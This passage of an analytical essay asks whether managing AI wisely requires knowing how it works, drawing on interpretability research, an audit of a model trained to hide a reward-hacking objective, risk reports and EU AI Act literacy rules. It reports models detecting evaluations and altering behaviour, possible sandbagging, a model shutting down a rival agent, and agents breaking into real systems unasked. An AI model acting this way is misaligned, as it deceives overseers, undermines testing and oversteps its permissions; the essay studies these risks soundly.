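*Social Control of Technological Risks* also discusses technologies whose rare failures could be catastrophic. It says nobody can reliably calculate all the ways a nuclear power station might fail, yet the industry has a good safety record overall, despite Chernobyl. The article attributes this record to backup systems, trained operators and having few sites to watch. This suggests people can manage a dangerous technology without foreseeing every failure, though nuclear engineers understand a reactor far better than anyone understands a language model. The article considers technologies with broad, loosely defined abilities among the hardest to manage, and a chatbot that people consult about anything from cafes to epilepsy is surely one of them.

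Jonas's duty to recognize ignorance is a strong reason for restraint when people can neither foresee the harm nor undo it, and some people even call for a halt to AI development. But restraint can also do permanent harm. Croy mentions the search for a cure for AIDS as a case where it could be reasonable to accept less flexibility to move faster.

What the director needs to know in advance therefore depends on which mistakes the hospital could still correct. If the system only flags patients for an extra check, a nurse can ignore a bad flag within a minute, but if it sends people home, the hospital may not learn of a mistake until a patient has died.

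### Who is to blame, and who pays

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates two questions that arise when something goes wrong: who is to blame for the harm, and who has to compensate the victims. It argues that they require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. This distinction responds to a possible defense of the necessity claim, that responsible management is impossible if nobody can explain what the system did.

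Clifford's story illustrates the difference. The shipowner was to blame, but the insurer paid, and the insurer had done nothing wrong. (It paid the wrong person, since the money went to the owner and not to the emigrants' relatives.)

Blame depends mostly on what people knew, what they did and what they could have done. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to consider whether each party contributed to the harm and whether it did so intentionally. They also considered whether the party should have prevented the harm, for example because of an earlier warning, and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. OpenAI's accounts largely answer these questions for the April update. The company did not intend the flattery, but its testers had warned it and a test would have taken little effort. Knowing which parts of the network produced the flattery would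 add little to this assessment.

To get compensation in many legal systems, victims have to prove that someone's fault or a defect in the product caused their injury. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that opacity is likely to remain one of the most serious obstacles to proving this. But lawmakers can change what victims have to prove. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm that its product causes even if the company was not careless. The victim must still show that the product's advice led to the injury, but not why the product gave that advice. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) favors this approach for some harms that many people contributed to, because otherwise the victims bear the cost as if the harm were bad luck.

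Some researchers think opacity does more damage to accountability. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists it among the conditions that prevent people from holding anyone to account, along with companies' use of disclaimers to shift responsibility to users. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) takes the opposite view, that human intentions shape every layer of a machine learning system, so courts can trace responsibility to the people who made each choice. The word "intention" fits the ChatGPT update imperfectly, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users. But people there chose to reward users' approval and to release the result, and others can judge those choices without being able to explain the model.

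A better argument for requiring some explanation is that people who suffer from a decision are owed reasons for it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) accepts this and concludes that institutions should avoid systems that make the decision and leave people only to check it. It allows opaque systems in other roles, as long as someone can still explain the decision. A nurse who decides which patient goes first, using the triage system as a second opinion, can give the patient a reason. The director also owes people an explanation of why the hospital uses the system at all. If a nurse had reported that the system underrated patients with short notes, and the director had done nothing, the director could not excuse this by saying that nobody understands how the model works.

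## The proposal to look inside AI models before deploying them

In April 2025, the month in which OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering update, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to be able to examine the inside of a finished model and find its faults before they show up in its answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that future AI systems will be so central to the economy and national security, and so autonomous, that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Amodei adds a research program and a timetable to Wiener's earlier call for understanding to keep pace with performance.

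### What ignorance makes harder

Amodei argues that many worries about AI arise because people can't see how models work. The most serious is deception. Developers do not choose a model's inner workings, so training might produce a model that misleads people or tries to gain power. Nobody could rule this out by talking to the model. He compares that to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but is not a reliable test.

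Amodei also worries about misuse. Companies train models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, for example, and users look for "jailbreaks", or ways around the refusals. At present the only way to discover a jailbreak is to try it. Being able to see what dangerous knowledge a model contains might let someone block all jailbreaks systematically. Opacity also limits useful applications. Amodei says that lenders cannot use such models to assess mortgages where the law requires an explanation of each decision.

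Deception gives the necessity claim the most support because it could make testing, the main alternative to understanding, unreliable. Better tests could have exposed the weakness of lime juice, the pneumonia network's error about asthma and ChatGPT's flattery, because none of these changed when tested. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave differently during the test, so more testing could just produce more good results. Horvitz and West have a similar fear.

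Amodei conceded in the essay that nobody yet had solid evidence of deception in real-world conditions, and he sympathized with people who found the theoretical arguments unconvincing. There is now more evidence for part of the worry. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that in some scenarios Anthropic's models recognized that they were being evaluated and changed their behavior as a result. Anthropic also says that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous abilities. This weakens an assumption behind every behavioral test, that a model acts the same way when tested as when used, though it doesn't show that any model has hidden a plan from its developers.

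Amodei ultimately wants a "brain scan" for AI models that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, much as doctors use an MRI machine. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei bet that a dependable scan for even very advanced AI would exist within five to ten years.

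### Does the essay say not to deploy?

Amodei objects to *total* ignorance of how AI systems work, and thinks that each advance in interpretability helps somewhat. He writes about what humanity knows, which fits the collective reading. His essay is also easy to read as an argument for the deployment reading, because he says he is very concerned about deploying powerful systems without better interpretability. But he has in mind systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", not software like a hospital's triage system.

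He thought such systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027, but his bet was for five to ten years after the essay, or 2030 to 2035. If he meant that developers must be able to look inside these systems before deploying them, they might have to hold them back for three years or more. He proposed much milder measures: more research, rules that make companies disclose how they test their models, and export controls on chips, so that democratic countries could use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability. Even two extra years after 2027 would end before 2030, the earliest date in his bet. He also opposed making scans compulsory, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify what companies should do.

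Amodei does not ask developers to stop, because he thinks the forces driving AI progress are too powerful to stop, though people can steer that progress. That is a prediction about what companies and governments will do. Someone could accept it and still think that deploying the systems would be unwise.

Amodei also has an interest in the answer, because he runs a company that sells the models he says nobody understands. Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. His admission of ignorance is still credible, since a seller would normally prefer not to make it. His conclusion that companies should study their models while they keep building them calls for more caution, because it lets his company stay in business.

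By September 2026 his position had changed, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* Amodei (2026) says that developers must increase models' capabilities more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to use some of the extra time for interpretability and testing, and that he does not mean development should halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that whether people lose control of a model depends on several things, including looking inside it, training it carefully, and developers' willingness to hold it back.

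The company's conduct is similarly mixed. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei points out that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. It was waiting for stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, not for an explanation of how the models work. Amodei had also called for the government to have the power to block releases. The critic objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility, but a company that accepted the deployment reading would have kept the commitment.

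### How researchers find features and circuits

Amodei's hopes rest on mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes as explaining neural networks by uncovering their causal mechanisms. The field began with models that recognize images. Researchers found single units that responded to wheels and others to cars, and they could see that a car unit became more active when wheel units detected wheels below the body of the car.

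Language models were harder, because most of their units respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The cause is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept is a pattern across several of them. An invented network with only two units can represent three concepts this way:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Chocolate | −0.5 | 0.87 |
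| Sarcasm | −0.5 | −0.87 |

All three concepts affect unit 1, so it has no single meaning, but their patterns can still be told apart. We can check for Texas by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the Texas row and adding the results. A text about Texas scores 1, while a text about chocolate scores −0.5. If a text is about both, the patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each concept's check gives only 0.5. The concepts are therefore easy to distinguish when few are active at once, but harder to distinguish when many are.

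Researchers can see the activity of the units but don't have the table, so they have to work backward to recover it. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity from a long list of patterns while using as few of them as possible for any one text. Researchers call these patterns "features". To work out what a feature stands for, a person or another AI model reads the passages in which it is active. Amodei mentions a feature for hedging or hesitating, and one for genres of music that express discontent.

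Such a label is a guess that researchers can test by changing the feature. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Experiments like this give researchers some understanding of the model beyond a list of labels.

A circuit is a group of features that affect one another. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". A researcher could test this by replacing the "Texas" feature with one for California and seeing whether the model answers "Sacramento".

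Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so these could be 3% of the total or less. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expects there are millions. The methods can answer particular questions about a model, but they are far from explaining all of it.

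### An audit of a model with a planted objective

Finding features is of little use to a manager unless it helps someone find faults. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked other researchers, who did not know the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model.

The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, a program that rates a model's answers during training in place of a human judge. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Afterward it also exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Further training taught it not to reveal the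 objective when asked.

Of the four teams that investigated, three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed to find it.

The three winning teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. Amodei says that some teams made productive use of interpretability tools. But the result doesn't show that the teams succeeded because of those tools, since all three could also read the documents that had taught the model its objective, which gave them design knowledge. To separate the effects of the tools and the documents, an experimenter would have to give some teams only the weights and others only the data. The experiment would also need more than one team without access to either, to show that the fourth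 team wasn't just unlucky.

Marks and colleagues then compared eight auditing techniques in a follow-up whose investigators already knew the model's hidden objective. One technique had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned to hide its objective when writing the assistant's replies, but it could reveal the objective when writing the user's part. So better questions might have narrowed the gap between the teams.

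The audit was also easier than a real one because the teams had good reason to suspect there was something to find. An auditor who examines an ordinary model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the fault is well hidden. The experiment is still relevant to the hospital director. A director who can only type notes into the triage system and read its recommendations has the same access as the team that failed, and would do well to ask whether anyone independent of the company has had more.

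### Doubts about reliability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the search for mechanisms is a mistake. They compare AI models to the weather, another complex system in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly. Meteorologists predict storms without following every molecule in the air. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behavior into a paragraph that a person could grasp. If someone could, the model would not have needed to be so big. A shorter explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

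They also point to weak results in past interpretability research. In one study, a unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers used a different set of sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the model Chinchilla that seemed to handle one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

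Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh, since teams in the audit had used the tools with some success two months earlier. The argument about compression is also weaker than it looks, because a manager doesn't need a short explanation of everything a model does and may only need to know whether it tends to mislead people. But the point about unusual cases still holds, because a short explanation could leave out a rare tendency to mislead people.

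The weather comparison doesn't support managing by track record alone, either. Meteorologists ignore single molecules, but they use the physics of air and heat. Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to look inside models, but at a larger scale, by studying patterns across many units and using them to make models more honest. A theory at about that level of detail would have been enough to help the navy with scurvy.

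Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also doubts that looking inside a model can reliably reveal deception, but for different reasons. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that many people hold testing to a stricter standard than interpretability. They reason, as Nanda once did, that only a look inside can be trusted, because a deceptive model could fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its "thoughts". Superposition and errors in the tools also prevent confident conclusions, and it is especially hard to prove that a model is not deceptive. Finding a feature for deception would be evidence of a problem, but researchers who found none might simply have missed it.

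Nanda doesn't expect current lines of research, with or without interpretability, to produce highly reliable safeguards for systems far more intelligent than people. He recommends combining imperfect methods. If ten methods each caught half of all dangerous models, and each method's misses were unrelated to the others', together they would miss only about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). If all ten missed the same models, using all of them would be no better than using one. On this view, interpretability is worth having because it may fail in different cases from tests of behavior.

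### More modest aims at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. That year Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarized him as believing that the field's most ambitious goal, to understand deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking, is probably dead. In December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses safety-related problems on which it can measure whether a method works on today's models.

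Some methods that work are simple. 80,000 Hours quotes Nanda calling himself "a big convert to probes". A probe is a weighted sum of the activity of a model's units, much like the scores in Samuel's checkers program. Researchers set the weights using labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and treat a high total as an alarm.

Steering is another method. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes obvious tests and ordinary requests. The difference between the two gives them a pattern for "this is a test", which they can subtract as the model runs. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behavior may have depended on recognizing the test. Nanda found it encouraging that steering did better than more complex methods when Anthropic used it on a Claude Sonnet model.

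A probe can warn of a problem without showing how the model reached its answer. In that respect it is more like Wiener's count of unsold bottles than an explanation of how the factory works. Steering improves knowledge of a model's behavior by making tests harder for the model to recognize. Both methods require access to the model's insides but not an understanding of its mechanism, so they weaken the case that managers must have that understanding, though they strengthen the case for giving auditors the weights.

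### Why outside reviewers thought the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic had to judge how dangerous its newest models were without the scan that Amodei wanted. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms. As evidence against severe hidden misalignment, the company cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the new models, and an assessment of their behavior and aims. Most of this evidence is knowledge of how models are designed and how they behave.

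Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February but has since raised its rating to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one experiment where several AI agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, the model Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was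 fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed it. These terms could have biased the review in Anthropic's favor, so they give little reason to discount its criticism.

If METR is right, people could reasonably judge these models to be low-risk without knowing how they work. This counts against the claim that managing AI wisely always requires knowing how it works, at least for models that can't do much damage. But the same reasoning is a poor basis for judging the next model, because people would need to know more about a model that could do serious damage.

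The models are also changing fast. A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Evidence that models have limited capabilities comes from tests, which sandbagging could distort. METR (2026) worried in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report that models' awareness of being tested weakened the company's assessment.

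In a filing for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that misleading evaluations could lead to the deployment of models whose behavior nobody can adequately verify, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

The same filing shows that an inspection just before deployment can come too late. During cybersecurity tests, four AI models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems because a contractor's mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One obtained administrator access and reached someone's personal information. The OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei also acted during a test. In both cases the harm came before the model's release to customers, so a rule that forbade only deployment would not have prevented it. Developers need some assurance before they let a model act, even in a test. Amodei partly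 addresses this by proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and examine how they train models as well as the finished product.

### Three conclusions from the same ignorance

Amodei wants researchers to find out quickly how AI works. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agree that people don't know how it works, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they call for an international agreement to prevent anyone from building a system much more intelligent than people. They argue that training does not let developers choose what an AI system ends up aiming at, and that such a system would pursue its own strange aims and kill everyone in the process, leaving nobody a second try.

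The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a third conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that people have time to test AI systems, limit what the systems control and help institutions absorb failures and recover. They expect AI to change society over decades because organizations adopt new technology slowly. An AI model often can't detect whether an email it writes is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and banks' checks may be a better defense. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

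Ignorance of the mechanism does not lead to any of these conclusions without further premises.

| Conclusion | What else has to be true | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurry to understand (Amodei) | Interpretability can mature in time, and nobody can stop AI development altogether | Models keep improving faster than the tools for examining them |
| Stop building (Yudkowsky and Soares) | A superintelligent system would have aims nobody chose, the first failure would be final, and countries could enforce a halt | Researchers learn to find and correct hidden aims in weaker models, and the methods keep working as models improve |
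| Test and build resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Failures stay small enough to correct, and people can limit what AI systems control | Systems get around the limits and cause damage faster than institutions can respond |

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. AI agents broke into real systems, which makes it harder to be confident that people can limit what AI controls. But the damage was small and the companies involved could investigate it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Amodei thinks the damage will not stay small, and feared in September that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that recovering from small failures is no evidence that people could recover from one caused by a system that can outwit them.

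Yudkowsky and Soares go further than the deployment reading, since they oppose even building the systems. Their argument depends heavily on the premise that the first failure would be final. If people could correct a mistake, they could learn from it, as Collingridge recommended, and not knowing how the systems work would be a reason to start small. Because of this premise, their argument has little bearing on a triage system that flags patients for an extra check.

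Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because learning about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. But he says today's models are an almost endless source of insight. If so, people sometimes have to build a system before they can understand it, as Samuel did with his checkers program. That is no reason to keep building stronger models, though, because researchers have identified perhaps a few percent of the features in a model from 2024 and would have plenty left to study if development stopped.

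## The European duty of AI literacy and experiments on its premise

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since February 2025 it has required organizations that develop or use AI to work on the "AI literacy" of their staff, including ordinary users. This duty gives legal force to a mild version of the claim that managing AI wisely requires knowing how it works.

### What the AI Act asks people to know

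Article 3 of the Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI systems in an informed way and be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition covers providers, who develop AI systems; deployers, who use them in their work; and the people the systems affect. For the triage system, these are the company, the hospital and the patients. Awareness of opportunities and harm is knowledge of AI's effects. Informed deployment may require more than that, but the definition does not specify how much more.

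The duty in Article 4 applies to staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on an organization's behalf. What they should learn depends on their background, where they will use the system and the people it will be used on. A nurse who reads a triage system's recommendations therefore needs different training from the engineer who connects it to the hospital's records.

In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) defend a flexible standard of this kind. They argue that whether someone understands enough depends on who the person is, what they are trying to understand and why. A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities, although neither could do the other's job. But an explanation that satisfies a nurse can still be false, because the truth does not vary with the audience.

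The Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists emergency patient triage among these, so the director's system would probably count. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", watch for unexpected performance and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking, and to override or stop the system.

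Most of this is behavior knowledge. A nurse has to know that the system does badly with very short notes, but not why. The requirement to interpret output correctly comes closest to mechanism knowledge, but it refers to the available interpretation tools, and those tools explain little about a large language model.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is not a kind of knowledge, but OpenAI's testers found when they were overruled that competence, training and support are of little use without it.

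| Provision | Whose knowledge | Which kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 3, definition | Providers, deployers and affected people | Mainly knowledge of effects |
| Article 4, literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI for an organization | Whatever suits the person and the use |
| Article 14, oversight | The people who oversee a high-risk system | Behavior knowledge, and knowledge of how the system affects their own judgment |
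| Article 26, deployers | The people whom the deployer appoints as overseers | Not specified, but enough to be competent |

None of these provisions requires anyone in the hospital to know the mechanism. The company needs some knowledge of the design, because the Act requires it to look for biases and correct them. So the law fits the collective reading much better than the personal one, and its most specific requirements apply to the overseers, not the director who signs the contract.

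But relying on a group takes some organization. Zhu and colleagues say that a group understands something collectively only if its members can find and combine one another's expertise, examine their disagreements, and still do both after people leave. The hospital would not meet this standard just by keeping a folder of training slides on its network.

Article 14 also contains a limited form of the deployment reading, because it makes knowledge of how a system behaves a condition of deployment. Once the article applies, a company will not be allowed to sell a system for triage if it cannot make the system's limitations understandable to the people overseeing it.

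### What changed in 2026

Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* originally required organizations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the proposal would have moved the literacy duty from companies to the EU and national authorities.

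Two European data protection bodies objected. In a January 2026 press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported simpler rules but insisted that these must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. They wanted companies to keep their duty. Any duty lawmakers also gave the Commission and national governments should be additional, according to an account of their opinion on the website of Romania's data protection authority (dataprotection.ro).

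The European Union's final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, is a compromise. It keeps the duty on companies but requires them only to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". A new sentence adds that companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. The Commission and national governments must help, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

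The old wording gave training a goal, a sufficient level of literacy, against which an inspector could have judged it. Like the new wording, it did not require success, so a hospital that had done its best could have complied even if some nurses learned little. But under the new wording, an hour-long course that leaves nurses no better informed might be enough.

The regulation justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organization and was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. It also says that literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires. Cost is a reasonable concern for small companies, but a small clinic can use the same triage system as a large hospital and do the same harm to each patient. The data protection bodies similarly noted, about other exemptions in the package, that a company's size may not be decisive because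 AI can operate at scale and autonomously.

In *EU AI Act*, KI-Campus (2026) welcomed the survival of Article 4. KI-Campus is an AI learning platform, so it has a stake in the duty to train people.

The omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. For the uses listed in Annex III, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, they apply from August 2, 2028. The European Union says it postponed the rules because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The data protection bodies accepted that some of these reasons were at least partly objective, but they worried that the delay might harm people's rights because the field changes so fast.

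As a result, a European hospital must already support its nurses' AI literacy, but the Act does not yet require that the people overseeing a triage system be able to understand its limitations. Even after the new date, a system already on the market can generally stay on sale without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This rule makes some sense, because a system's track record becomes least reliable when its design changes, as the navy found with limes. But it also gives companies a reason not to improve old systems when they should.

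### Do people judge better when they can see how a model works?

Both sides of the argument over Article 4 assumed that literacy leads to better decisions. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked a total of 3,800 people across their experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Versions of the model used either few or many features of an apartment, but all made the same predictions. Some participants could see how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its predictions.

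People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, so they had gained some understanding of it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

A difference in circumstances may explain why this result seems to conflict with the pneumonia case and with Rudin's argument for readable models. The pneumonia researchers studied their models' rules before anyone used them, and had medical knowledge to compare them with. The people pricing apartments had to judge one case after another while also looking at the model's arithmetic. A readable model may therefore help a hospital decide whether to buy a triage system, but distract the nurse who uses it.

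People in the experiment who saw only the model's predictions could still correct some of its mistakes, because they could compare a price with what they knew about apartments. This is a counterexample to the premise that judging an AI system requires knowing how it works, but only for judging single outputs of a simple model. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to release a system, which is a different task.

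### Who is eager to use AI?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) supports the worry about ignorance. In data from several countries and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. This was because they were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require human qualities, not because they thought it more capable or more ethical. The pattern was weaker for tasks that people do not think of as distinctively human.

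A director who finds the triage system magical is likely to ask the salesperson too few questions. The researchers suggest that companies may benefit from marketing to people with lower AI literacy, which gives sellers little reason to educate buyers.

But some of the eager users may have been right to use AI, and some of the reluctant ones may have turned down something that would have helped them. To connect literacy with wisdom, researchers would also have to show that people who know more about AI are better at judging when to use it.

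### Technical knowledge and overconfidence

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people using AI can tell how well they are doing. The researchers gave participants in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT beside each one, and required them to send it at least one message per problem. At the end, participants guessed how many they had got right. In a second study, the researchers promised a small bonus for an accurate guess and added a group that worked without AI.

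| Group | People | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

Using ChatGPT raised people's scores by more than three points. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than people working with it. In the first study, 59% of participants said they relied on it heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* likewise reports that most people rarely sent more than one message per question.

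Everyone using ChatGPT then filled in a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding did not score better on the problems, but they overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was weak, at 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. In the first study, someone whose claimed technical understanding was one standard deviation above average overestimated by roughly 0.8 of a problem more than the average person.

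In the second study, these people were also somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though there was no clear sign of this in the first. Skill at using AI, which the questionnaire measured separately, was not reliably linked to overestimating one's score in either study.

Because participants rated their own knowledge, the study cannot show that technical knowledge makes people overconfident, as Socrates thought skill had made the craftsmen. Someone who overestimates their understanding of AI will probably overestimate their test score too, which would produce the same correlation even if real knowledge made people more modest. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge the problem of self-rating. They also did not give the questionnaire to the group without AI, so the pattern might have nothing to do with using AI.

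Members of that group overestimated their scores by as much as the people with ChatGPT did, so the second study gives little reason to blame AI for the size of the error. Still, a hospital should not choose its overseers by asking who feels they understand AI, and a director who is confident of understanding it has no special reason to trust that confidence.

### Training that changes what people do

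Two experiments from 2026 looked at what people did with AI as well as what they thought about themselves. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy workshop improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. This is the best support for a duty like Article 4, because the students' conduct improved. Their ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes hardly changed and did not predict how they behaved or how well they did on the task, which is another reason to be careful with the results of Fernandes and colleagues' questionnaire.

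Defenders of the necessity claim can also take some encouragement from the workshop, because people who had learned about AI used it better. But students can learn to question a model's answers without learning how the model produces them. To support the claim, an experiment would have to separate the effects of these two kinds of learning.

A hospital could test whether knowing how AI works improves nurses' judgment. One group of nurses would learn how developers train a language model, a second would study cases that the triage system had got wrong, and a third would receive no lessons. Each nurse would then rank fifty invented patients while seeing the system's recommendations, ten of which would be wrong. The hospital would count the right recommendations that nurses rejected as well as the wrong ones, because a nurse who rejected everything would catch every mistake. If the first group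 did best, and did so again when the system failed in a new way, that would be good evidence that knowing how AI works improves judgment.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 participants in which feedback led people to hand less work to an AI assistant. The feedback was designed to make them attend to their own thinking and did not depend on teaching them about AI. It did not make them noticeably better at predicting their scores on the final test. People in all the groups, with and without AI, underestimated their scores by between about half a question and one question out of six, so overconfidence is not inevitable when people use these tools.

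Fernandes and colleagues recommend changes of this kind to the tools themselves. Software could show how uncertain its answer is, or prompt users to think before accepting it and to review their work afterward. In the hospital, the triage system could wait until the nurse had entered a ranking before showing its own. That would protect a patient from automation bias even if the nurse had learned nothing from the training.

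### What an average can prove

None of these experiments could refute the necessity claim by comparing averages. The claim is that no one manages AI wisely without knowing how it works. Suppose researchers could tell wise decisions from lucky ones, and they compared 100 managers who had learned how AI works with 100 who knew nothing about it. The averages would show which group did better, but not whether anyone in the second group managed AI wisely.

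| Wise managers with the knowledge | Wise managers without it | The necessity claim | Value of teaching it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | False | It appears to help |
| 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 | False | It appears to do harm |
| 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Not refuted | It appears to help a little |

In the first row, the knowledge helps but isn't necessary, because 20 people succeeded without it. The last row is consistent with the knowledge being necessary but would not prove it. If nobody in a sample of 100 succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The 100 managers might also have failed because they lacked behavior knowledge rather than mechanism knowledge.

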